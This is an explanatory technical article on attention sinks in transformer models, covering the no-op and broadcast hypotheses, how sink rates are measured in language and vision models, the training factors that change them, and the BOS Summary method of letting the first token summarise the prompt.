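# Broadcast attention heads and attention sinks in transformers

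## How attention moves information, and what a sink is

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, and repeatedly updates its description of each item with information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models and many image models now use it. Attention is the step that moves information from one item to another. In many trained transformers, a large part of the attention goes to one or a few positions in the sequence, called attention sinks, whatever the input is about. The sink is often the first position.

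A sink may harmlessly absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere, or it may hold information that all the other positions receive. A plot of the attention weights can look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the computation that uses those weights.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word, and in a vision transformer it is a small square of the image. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original transformer) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so only attention can move information between positions.

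Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so the vector at a given depth is the token's original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a channel between layers. What one layer writes stays readable until a later layer cancels it.

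An attention block consists of several heads in parallel, eight per layer in the original model. The block is usually described as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to each head adding its own update to the stream, so it makes sense to ask what a single head does. In these terms, a head does nothing at a position exactly when the vector it adds there is zero.

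### Queries, keys and values

For each position $i$, a head takes the residual stream vector $x_i$ and multiplies it by three learned matrices. The results are a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query at one position and the key at another determine how much attention passes between them, and the value is what the attended position supplies. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a theory text on deep learning, describes the arrangement as a memory in which keys are addresses and values are contents. In symbols,

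$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$, and $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The softmax turns these scores into weights. Another learned matrix then maps $o_i$ back to the width of the residual stream.

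Row $i$ of the matrix $A$ holds all the weights of position $i$. Add them up and the numerator becomes the same sum as the denominator:

$$\sum_j A_{ij} = \frac{\sum_j \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})} = 1$$

Exponentials are positive, so every attention weight is positive, and the weights at each position always sum to 1. Low scores don't reduce this total, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. If all the scores in a row of four are −10, the softmax returns 0.25 for each, as it would if they were all +10.

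The output is thus a weighted average of value vectors. This average can be near zero either because the values cancel one another or because nearly all the weight falls on a position whose own value is near zero. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that once one position holds nearly all the weight, the others have too little weight to cancel its value.

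### One attention pattern, two outputs

In this example, a head attends over four tokens, and its value vectors have two entries each. The scores at the fourth position, for tokens 1 to 4, are 3.81, 0.92, 0.41 and 0. Their exponentials are 45.15, 2.51, 1.51 and 1.00, which add up to 50.17. Dividing each exponential by the total gives weights of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Tokens 2, 3 and 4 have the value vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1).

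Now give the first token a value vector close to zero, (0.02, −0.01). The output at position 4 is

$$0.90\,(0.02, -0.01) + 0.05\,(2, 0) + 0.03\,(0, 2) + 0.02\,(-1, 1) = (0.098,\ 0.071)$$

Replace that one vector with (2, −1), which is a hundred times longer and about as long as the other tokens' values, and keep everything else:

$$0.90\,(2, -1) + 0.05\,(2, 0) + 0.03\,(0, 2) + 0.02\,(-1, 1) = (1.88,\ -0.82)$$

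The same calculation at all four positions, with similar weights in each row, gives this:

| Position | Weights on tokens 1–4 | Output, first value (0.02, −0.01) | Output, first value (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02 | (0.08, 0.09) | (1.86, −0.80) |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | (0.12, 0.09) | (1.86, −0.78) |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.02, 0.05, 0.03 | (0.03, 0.12) | (1.81, −0.77) |
| 4 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | (0.10, 0.07) | (1.88, −0.82) |

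With the near-zero value, the head adds vectors of length 0.12 to 0.15, which barely change the residual stream. With the large value, it adds nearly the same vector, of length about 2, at every position. A heat map of the weights would show one bright column in either case.

A token contributes its weight times its value vector to a head's output, so the length of the value vector (the value norm) matters as much as the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) made this point about real models in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They measured the length after applying the head's output matrix, because the matrix can stretch or shrink the value vector before it enters the residual stream.

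### Masks and special tokens

The head in the example is bidirectional, meaning every position can attend to every other. Vision transformers usually work this way, and so does the language model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and it can use the text on both sides of them.

Models that generate text learn to predict the next token, so they must not have access to it in advance. A causal mask blocks access by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions get zero weight and the remaining weights still sum to one. Under a causal mask, the fourth row of the table would stay the same. The first row would become 1, 0, 0, 0 because the first token can attend only to itself, and the head's output there would be that token's own value vector.

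Sinks are often tokens that the model's designers added to the input. BERT's inputs begin with [CLS], short for classification, and have a [SEP], or separator, after each stretch of text. Devlin and colleagues trained classifiers on the final vector of [CLS], which they used to represent the whole input. Many vision transformers also have a [CLS] token alongside the image patches. Inputs to causal language models commonly start with a beginning-of-sequence token, BOS. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a causal language model, almost 80% of the attention goes to BOS, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* But the token's position seems to matter more than which token it is, since *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that the first token draws this attention in causal models even when it is not BOS.

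### No-op and broadcast

Definitions of a sink differ in how much they assume. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a sink as something that gets a great deal of attention but contributes little meaning. Fesser and colleagues require only that a position attract disproportionate attention from many others. Their definition is the better starting point for anyone who has found a head that attends this way and doesn't yet know what it does, because it doesn't assume that the sink contributes little meaning.

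According to the no-op hypothesis (named after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing), the sink's value vector is close to zero. A head's attention weights must sum to one, but if most of that weight goes to the sink, the head's output is close to zero ($o_i \approx 0$) and the residual stream stays almost unchanged. A head can therefore be active at the few positions where its function applies and attend to the sink at the rest.

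Under the broadcast hypothesis, the sink $s$ has a large value vector $v_s$, and each position $i$ that attends to the sink receives roughly $A_{is} v_s$, the same vector up to a scaling factor. The payload is the information that vector carries.

In a stronger sense, "broadcast" means that the sink summarises the input for the other positions. This requires two steps. The token must first collect information from other positions, which makes it an aggregator token, and other positions must then read from it. In the attention matrix, row $s$ gives the positions that the sink reads from, and column $s$ gives the positions that read from the sink. The bright column that people notice is therefore evidence only of the second step. The two steps also cannot happen in the same layer, because a head computes its values from the residual stream before that layer's attention adds anything to it.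 Other positions can read what a token collects in one layer only from the next layer onward.

Either step can occur without the other. In a causal language model, the first token's attention row is 1, 0, 0, … in every head of every layer, so it never collects anything from other tokens. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when this token is BOS, the vector that later positions repeatedly attend to carries no information about the input. Those positions may still read a payload from it, but the payload must be the same for every text. In the last layer of BERT, [CLS] collects information by spreading its attention widely, but there is no later attention layer to read the result. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured the average entropy of its attention weights there at 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49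 tokens, in inputs of at most 128 tokens.

A small value norm doesn't show that a sink has no effect, either. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs (2026)*, a study of language models that also take in sound and video, treats the sink's contribution as a bias that the head adds to every token's output, and argues that sink values of small magnitude are not redundant. Most positions attend strongly to the sink, so even a small value vector reaches nearly all of them. The table's two columns are the ends of a continuum, and a real head can fall anywhere along it.

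### Where the two ideas came from

Both hypotheses appear in the 2019 study of BERT by Clark and colleagues. They ran about 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model and found that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. A token that occurs twice in a 128-token input would get about 1/64 by chance. They first considered that [SEP] might gather information from its segment for other heads to read. In that case, [SEP] should attend broadly across the segment, but they found that more than 90% of its attention stayed on the two [SEP] tokens.

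They proposed instead that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op" for when a head's function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and at words where that relation doesn't apply, it mostly attends to [SEP]. They also computed how sensitive BERT's training loss is to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the loss's sensitivity to that attention becomes very small. This is decent evidence, although a gradient only measures the effect of small changes and the study didn't look at the value vectors. A year later, Kobayashi and colleagues examined those vectors on the same data. They found that the vectors [SEP] contributes in BERT were generally small despite the large attention weights, and that the more attention [SEP] received, the shorter its transformed value vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69).

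The early evidence for causal models was thinner. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found that GPT-2 small directs 57% of its attention to the first token on average, and that some heads exceed 97%. They called this "null attention", a default for when no other token is relevant, and filtered it out before studying the rest. This was a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. Barbero and colleagues later found a head that fits this explanation in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In the example they plotted, BOS has the smallest value norm of all the tokens and the apostrophe has the largest.

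*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name while explaining why causal language models broke down once the first few tokens dropped out of memory. It attributes the concentration of attention to the constraint that attention weights sum to one, and its location to the causal mask. Every later position can see the first tokens, so training can easily make them a shared place to put excess attention. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, the word comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node that receives flow and passes none on. The term therefore fits the no-op reading better than it fits broadcast sinks, which pass on a lot of information.

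The idea of a shared working space developed separately, mostly in research on images. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) proposed that large vision transformers reuse patches with redundant content to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. They gave the models extra tokens, called registers, for this purpose instead, and credited the mechanism to Memory Transformers, a 2020 design for language tasks. *VGGT-Ω (2026)*, a vision model that handles many images at once, has registers in every image designed to gather global information and exchange it between images.

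For several years, language model researchers mostly described sinks as places to put surplus attention, while vision model researchers described them as memory. Fesser and colleagues compared the two accounts and found both kinds of sink within a single pretrained vision transformer, using tests based on value norms and on how similar the head's outputs are across positions. Their evidence comes from bidirectional image models, in which any token can attend to all the others.

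## Finding the positions that most others attend to

You can find a sink by running the model on some text, saving each head's attention matrix and averaging every column. The average of column $k$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to position $k$. In the four-token example above, the columns average 0.895, 0.0425, 0.04 and 0.0225, so the first token gets nearly 90% of the attention.

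Under a causal mask, positions before $k$ can't attend to it, and their rows would only add zeros to the average. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* therefore leaves them out. For head $h$ in layer $l$ and a text of $T$ tokens, the score of position $k$ is

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}^{l,h}$$

The scores of the last few positions are computed from very few rows. The final token's score comes from only one row, its attention to itself, so a high score there is not evidence of a sink.

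The sink rate turns these scores into one figure for the whole model. It is the share of heads, out of $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, whose score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\left[\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a head that passes and 0 otherwise. Published sink rates are nearly always for the first position, $k = 1$.

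For single heads, Fesser and colleagues instead call position $s$ an $\epsilon$-sink for a set of positions if every position in the set puts a weight of at least $1 - \epsilon$ on it. The lowest weight on the first token in the example is 0.88, so that token is an $\epsilon$-sink for all four positions if $\epsilon$ is at least 0.12. (A larger $\epsilon$ makes this definition looser but the sink rate stricter.) The advantage of this definition is that it identifies which positions use the sink. Suppose half the positions in one head put all their weight on BOS and the rest put none there, while in another head every position puts half its weight on BOS. Both heads average 0.5, but only the first looks like a head that is active at some positions and idle at others.

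### Choosing a threshold

There is no principled way to set the threshold, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* acknowledges. It uses 0.3, which is fairly strict but not too sensitive to text length, and recommends comparing models at one fixed length, such as 64 tokens. Barbero and colleagues also mostly use 0.3, but use 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 family.

The choice of threshold can double the count. At 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found a sink rate of 45.97% for Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.3, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.69% for the same model. The model has 1,024 heads, so about 470 pass the stricter test and about 960 pass the looser one. Some of the gap may come from the two studies using different texts. Still, roughly half the heads appear to give the first token between 30% and 80% of their attention on average. These heads can't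 yet be called idle, because a good part of their attention goes to other tokens.

Another option is to compare each token with the average token. Su and colleagues describe a criterion that counts a token as a sink if its column sum is more than, for example, 1,000 times the mean column sum. Because every row sums to 1, the mean column sum is always 1, and no column sum can exceed the number of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens or fewer therefore can't contain a sink under this cutoff. The cutoff requires a token to receive an average attention weight above 0.5 in a text of 2,000 tokens, and above 0.1 in a text of 10,000.

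Sink mass, the average share of attention that goes to the first position across all heads and layers, is a measure that needs no threshold. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) use it in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* They cite a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, where the sink mass was 46.7% overall but 83% in one layer. An overall figure can't show whether half the heads attend almost entirely to the first position or all the heads attend to it moderately, so it is worth reporting both sink mass and sink rate for each layer.

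### How common sinks are

In causal language models, most heads have a first-token sink at the 0.3 threshold. At 0.8 it depends on the model:

| Model | Released | Threshold | Sink rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 0.3 | 77.00% | *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 0.3 | 92.47% | *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 0.3 | 99.02% | *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* |
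| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | 0.3 | 90.32% | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 0.8 | 45.97% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 0.8 | 73.49% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 0.8 | 78.29% | Barbero and colleagues |

Within the Llama 3.1 family, larger models have more strong sinks, but that may not hold in general. At the 0.3 threshold, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found a clear trend with size in only one of five model families, Pythia, though there can't be much of a trend when nearly every head passes the threshold. Even Pythia's 14-million-parameter model has sinks. The content of the text matters little, since Llama 3 8B still had a sink rate of 91.23% on random tokens. Its chat version had almost the same sink rate as the base model.

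All the models in the table are from 2024 or earlier. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) examines newer ones and reports the first layer in which at least half the heads give the first position an average weight above 0.3. In Qwen3-8B this was layer 3 for 10 of 50 prompts and layer 7 for the other 40. Qwen3.6-27B has no such starting point. Sinks come and go among the 16 of its 64 layers that use full attention. Of 50 prompts with 256 tokens each, 11 met the criterion at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 at layer 47 and none at layer 51.

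First-token sinks also persist in newer designs that restrict attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model in which each position attends only to a selected part of the context. Many heads still put considerable weight on the start of the sequence, even when the model isn't required to select it.

### What changes the count during training

Sinks appear early in training, but not from the start. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three language models of about a billion parameters and classified 52–81% of their heads as attending to BOS. In Pythia 1B, the first sinks appeared about 2% of the way through training, in several middle and late layers at once. Layers near the bottom developed sinks much later or never.

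*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports many training runs with small causal models, done to find out what affects attention sinks. The default model has about 60 million parameters and 80 heads and was trained on 5 billion tokens. Its sink rate was only 18.18%, far below that of the released models, so the direction of each change in sink rate is more informative than its size.

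| Change to the default run | First-token sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (weight decay 0.1) | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| No weight decay | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| Weight decay 2.0 | 6.13% | 4.23 |
| No position encoding | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| Learned position encoding | 33.13% | 3.79 |
| An extra key in each head, with a value of zero | 0.00% (73.34% on the extra key) | 3.72 |

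Weight decay, which pushes a model's weights towards zero during training, raised the sink rate up to a point, but too much damaged the model and removed the sinks. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened the sinks, even with extra training steps to compensate. Batch size made no difference, but the amount of distinct text did. Sinks disappeared when the model trained repeatedly on a small dataset for the same number of steps. Further checks in the study suggested that overfitting was not the cause.

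Changing the training data can move the sink. When a random token replaced the first token of every training sequence, the sink stayed in first position and the sink rate rose to 27.03%. When the first two tokens were random, the sink moved to the second, which had a rate of 14.08%, compared with 1.98% for the first. Putting a fixed token in second or third place also moved the sink to that token. In other runs, the opening tokens of each sequence could attend to one another freely, and the sink fell on one of them, though not always the first. The sink's position therefore depends on how training treats the opening tokens, and it doesn't have to be the first.

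Among the architectural changes, none of the position encodings removed the sink, and neither did moving the normalisation step to after each block (13.54%). Restricting each position's attention to a window of recent tokens prevented sinks only when the window was small. With larger windows, the sink was on the first token of the whole text, not the first token in each window.

In the last row of the table, which is the most relevant to the no-op hypothesis, each head had an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. The sink moved there from the first token without increasing the loss. Adding a learned value without a key left the sink on the first token (17.53%). When the extra key's fixed value was nonzero, attention moved away from that key as the value grew. At the largest size tested in one series, only 1.51% of heads had a sink there, and 25.88% had one on the first token. In these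 small models, sinks evidently tended to form at positions that added little to the output. Sigmoid attention, whose weights needn't sum to one, almost eliminated sinks.

### Training with and without BOS

Training documents vary in length, so developers usually join them end to end and cut the result into equal pieces, which is called packing. Most pieces then begin in the middle of a document, and BOS appears wherever a new document starts. Barbero and colleagues tested how this affects sinks, using causal models of about 120 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens in 2,048-token pieces. They measured the sink rate and the loss on 100 held-out texts, with and without BOS in front.

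| Training | Test input | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS | Text | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| BOS always first in the piece | BOS + text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| BOS always first in the piece | Text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| No BOS, no attention between documents | Text | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| BOS before each document, no attention between documents | BOS + text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| BOS before each document, no attention between documents | Text | 50.24% | 2.68 |

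A model trained without BOS forms a sink on whatever token comes first. If BOS always came first in training, the sinks are stronger, but removing BOS eliminates them and ruins the predictions. A loss of 2.69 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 15 tokens, and a loss of 7.56 to choosing among about 1,900. For the models in the last two rows, BOS preceded every document in training, but many training pieces still began mid-document without it, which is probably why these models keep working when it is missing.

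The experiment doesn't show whether the loss jumped because the sink was missing or because the model had never seen a text without BOS. Results from released models suggest that losing the sink isn't enough by itself to cause such a jump. When Peng and colleagues removed BOS from the input of Mistral-7B-v0.3, its sink rate fell from 87.45% to 1.87%, but its loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Their texts had at most 64 tokens, so sinks may matter more in longer texts.

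Llama 3.1 8B is closer to the middle case. Without BOS, its sink rate fell only from 93.69% to 89.40%, and nearly all of the difference came from the first two layers. From the third layer on, the rate was 95.39% with BOS and 95.35% without. Peng and colleagues attribute the contrast with Mistral to sliding-window attention. They say it kept BOS outside the attention window for much of Mistral's training, so the model never learned to use an ordinary first token as a sink.

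### Sinks in other positions

Sinks are most common at the first position, but they also form elsewhere. In BERT, where [SEP] is the main sink in the middle layers, heads in the early layers often attend to [CLS] and those in the deep layers to periods, according to Su and colleagues. In causal models, strong delimiters and other words with little meaning can also become sinks.

Some of these later sinks last for only part of the network. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines causal models from 11 families on long reasoning texts and reports what it calls secondary sinks in the Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ models, among others. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one text behave like ordinary tokens up to layer 22 and then become sinks. Secondary sinks last between 2 and 22 layers and usually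 fall on uninformative tokens. They emerge where the BOS sink is weakest, so they may compensate for it. Measuring the sink rate only at the first position misses them, as does testing with a 64-token prompt.

In vision transformers, the token that receives the most attention also changes with depth. Fesser and colleagues recorded this token for each image in two sizes of DINOv2 and in OpenCLIP. It was usually [CLS] in the early layers and a patch in the deeper layers. Because the patch can differ from image to image, averaging the attention matrices over many images would blur these sinks. It is better to find the strongest column for each image first and then average.

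In diffusion language models, the sink can move during generation. These models start with a sequence of mask tokens and fill them in over many steps, and each token can attend to tokens on both sides. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) found that as the text fills in, the sink tends to shift to the right in LLaDA-8B and to the left in Dream-7B, while MMaDA-8B's sinks mostly stay in place. About 37% of LLaDA's sinks were mask tokens, and another 37% were a whitespace token. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) attribute the movement to mask tokens, which often serve as sinks, because the set of masked positions changes at every step. When they added one permanent token that attended only to itself but was visible to all the others, much of the attention went to it, and most benchmark scores rose.

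Diffusion models also seem to depend less on any one sink. When Rulli and colleagues blocked attention to the strongest sink in each head, LLaDA's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 76% to 75%. A similar intervention reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a causal model, from 85% to 2%. The comparison is not quite fair, because they picked the token to block from the previous step's attention, so a sink that had since moved would not have been blocked. Blocking the top ten sinks reduced LLaDA's accuracy to 55%.

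### Measuring errors

Omitting BOS is the easiest mistake to make and can be the most serious. In a model like Mistral-7B-v0.3, the sinks vanish almost completely without it, so someone who forgot the token would conclude that the model has none. Software that prepares the input may or may not add BOS automatically, so it helps to check the token sequence. Repeating the first token also causes problems. When a text consisted of a single repeated token, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found sink rates of zero in the Llama and Mistral models it tested, because the copies all have identical internal states and the attention spreads out among them.

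Short prompts push the count up. Under a causal mask, the first token has an advantage even in a head with no preference at all, since the early positions have so few tokens to choose from. If every position spread its attention evenly, position $i$ would give the first token a weight of $1/i$, and its score would be

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}\right)$$

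A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average of 0.07 in a 64-token prompt but 0.34 in an 8-token prompt, so in the shorter prompt it would count as having a sink at the 0.3 threshold. Yang and Song leave the first 16 positions out of the average, which lowers this baseline to 0.03 for a 64-token prompt, and they also compare the measured attention with the baseline.

Text length affects real sinks as well as the baseline. In Qwen3.6-27B, 45 of 50 prompts met Yang and Song's criterion in at least one layer at 64 tokens, but only 27 did at 256. The type of text can matter too. In *The Singular Anchor*, Khalil found that in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models, short texts produced the most attention to the first token and computer code the least. It is better to measure on texts like those the model will process, and to report their length with the result.

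Some zeros come from the architecture. GPT-OSS-20B alternates full attention with sliding windows, and in the windowed layers later positions can't attend to the first token. Yang and Song therefore measured its sinks only in the full-attention layers. Including the windowed layers would lower the sink rate for reasons unrelated to what the heads had learned.

Averaging over inputs can also hide how a head behaves. Fesser and colleagues found heads in the large version of DINOv2 that had a sink for nearly 80% of images, beside heads that never had one. A head of the first kind may perform its main function on the remaining 20% of images. Keeping the score for each input, and the individual weights at each position in the heads of interest, lets you compare the inputs where a head uses the sink with those where it doesn't.

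## What the first token of a language model can carry

An attention sink on the first token of a causal language model can't broadcast a summary of the text, because the mask prevents that token from attending to any other token.

### Why the first position can't collect anything

Let $x_1^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream vector at the first position as it enters layer $\ell$. At the first layer, this vector is the embedding of the first token, plus a position vector in models that use one, and no other token affects it.

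Under the causal mask, the first row of attention weights is 1, 0, 0, … in every head, so head $h$ outputs the first token's own value vector, $W_V^h x_1^{(\ell)}$. With $W_O^h$ for the head's output matrix and $F_\ell$ for the feed-forward block, the layer's two updates are:

$$y_1^{(\ell)} = x_1^{(\ell)} + \sum_h W_O^h W_V^h\, x_1^{(\ell)}, \qquad x_1^{(\ell+1)} = y_1^{(\ell)} + F_\ell\big(y_1^{(\ell)}\big)$$

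Nothing on the right-hand side comes from another position. (The normalisation steps, left out here, also work on one position at a time.) So if $x_1^{(\ell)}$ depends only on the first token, $x_1^{(\ell+1)}$ does too, and by induction the same is true at every layer. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) calls this a closed dynamical system. You could compute the first token's state at every layer without seeing the rest of the text.

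They also tested eight prompts that all began with BOS. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, the standard deviation of the first position's state across prompts was exactly zero at every layer they measured, while the second position's state varied.

The argument also applies to later positions, but more weakly, because position $j$ can depend only on tokens 1 to $j$. If every prompt opens with the same three template tokens, a sink on the third is as constant as a sink on BOS. Later tokens can collect content from any tokens before them, which is why *Attention Sinks* describes the first token as a prompt-independent sink and punctuation sinks as prompt-dependent.

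You can check your own setup by running two unrelated texts that start with the same token and comparing the value vectors at the first position. If they differ by more than rounding error, the software may have put something else in front of the text, or the model may not be strictly causal.

### What it can send

If BOS always comes first, its value vector $v_1$ is the same for every text, so the first token contributes a fixed vector scaled by a varying weight $A_{i1}$. That weight depends on the query at position $i$ and on how well the other tokens match that query.

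The amount can still carry information about position. In a head that spreads its attention evenly, position $i$ receives $v_1/i$ from BOS, so the length of this contribution indicates how far into the text the position is. Ruscio and colleagues studied how attention depends on absolute position in models whose position encoding is supposed to convey only relative distance. In three Llama models, they attributed 64% to 82% of this dependence to the causal mask, which gives later positions more tokens to attend to. These figures are approximate because they were estimated by removing the mask from models trained with it.

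The direction of the sink's value vector seems to matter too. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* introduces OutRo, which rotates head outputs at the other positions towards the sink's value vector. With this rotation alone, the accuracy of the causal model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B on OmniBench, a set of questions about images and sound, rose from 40.19% to 40.90%. Rotating towards the value vector of a random text, audio or video token reduced it to about 36% or 37%. The gain is about as large as the variation between runs, but the losses are several times larger, so a random token's direction is not a substitute for the sink's.

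Without BOS, the first token can also pass on its own identity. Qwen-2.5-3B doesn't add BOS by default, and Ruscio and colleagues gave it 300 prompts that differed only in their first token. They measured the output of heads in layer 5 at a position 64 tokens later, along the direction in which it varied most. In two heads, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variance. Any variation had to start with the first token, but it could have travelled through the tokens in between. The better evidence for a direct route is that both heads put over 99% of their attention on the first token at that position. It is doubtful that the model needs this information, since Xiao and colleagues could replace the first four tokens of a text with line breaks with little loss in performance.

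The proof covers only the first token of the input, not the first token of the answer, which comes after the whole prompt and can attend to all of it. The distinction matters for properties such as the answer's language. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identifies 16 heads that largely control the answer's language in an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images). Replacing their outputs with those from a run in another language switched the answer to that language in 95.3% of cases without changing what it named. In a causal model with a fixed opening token, that token can't carry the prompt's language, so these heads must get it from later positions.

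### Lifting the mask for one row

The obvious experiment is to let BOS attend to the prompt and see whether the rest of the model can use what it collects. Zhu and colleagues did this with BOS Summary, which needs no training and changes one row of the mask in one layer, $\ell^*$:

1. The model processes the prompt as usual up to layer $\ell^*$.
2. In that layer, BOS can attend to every prompt token $j$, in every head. Its output changes from $v_1$ to $\sum_j A_{1j} v_j$.
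3. The model adds this output to BOS's residual stream and applies the normal mask from then on. Later layers compute BOS's keys and values from the new state, so other positions can read it.
4. The model generates its answer in the normal way, using the keys and values it stored while reading the prompt.

In the earlier four-token example, a causal mask gives the first position attention weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Removing the mask for that row changes them to 0.90, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02. With the first token's near-zero value vector, the output at that position changes from (0.02, −0.01) to (0.08, 0.09).

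Above layer $\ell^*$, a prompt token can receive information about later tokens through BOS. This is harmless when the prompt is complete before generation begins. In ordinary pretraining, where the model has to predict every token, it would leak information about the tokens being predicted.

There was little reason to expect BOS to collect anything useful. Under the normal causal mask, BOS can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and its query has no effect on the output. BOS uses the same query matrix as the other tokens, but training adjusts that matrix only for their queries.

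Zhu and colleagues tested what it collected on questions from MMStar, a benchmark about images, using the causal vision-language models Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They first measured how much the BOS state $x_{1,n}$ varied across $N$ inputs, relative to the length of its mean $\bar{x}_1$:

$$D = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert x_{1,n} - \bar{x}_1 \rVert}{\lVert \bar{x}_1 \rVert}$$

In the unmodified models, $D$ was close to zero. The proof predicts exactly zero for a fixed first token, so any remainder is probably rounding error. With BOS Summary, $D$ reached the level of an ordinary prompt token in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and exceeded that level in Qwen3-VL-8B.

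A state could vary like this without preserving anything recognisable, so they also ran a retrieval test. For each of 500 inputs, they averaged the states of all the other tokens in the unmodified model to get a signature of the content. After subtracting the mean from both sets, they compared each modified BOS state with all 500 signatures and checked whether the closest came from the same input. At the best layer, it did for 68% of inputs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, where chance is 0.2%. The rates fell again in the late layers.

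BOS therefore did pick up information specific to the prompt, but it is harder to tell how detailed that information was. The new output is a weighted average over the prompt's tokens, so some resemblance to a plain average of their states is unsurprising. Telling 500 different images and questions apart also doesn't require the details needed to answer the questions.

### Did the models answer better?

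Zhu and colleagues tested four vision-language models and two text models, each on four benchmarks. They compared BOS Summary with asking for the answer directly and with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering. BOS Summary also used the chain-of-thought prompt.

| Model | Input | Direct | Chain of thought | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Images and text | 66.95 | 72.62 | 74.27 |
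| Qwen3-VL-8B | Images and text | 63.29 | 77.26 | 78.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Images and text | 59.58 | 66.96 | 68.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Images and text | 65.25 | 72.69 | 73.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text | 52.35 | 56.20 | 60.86 |
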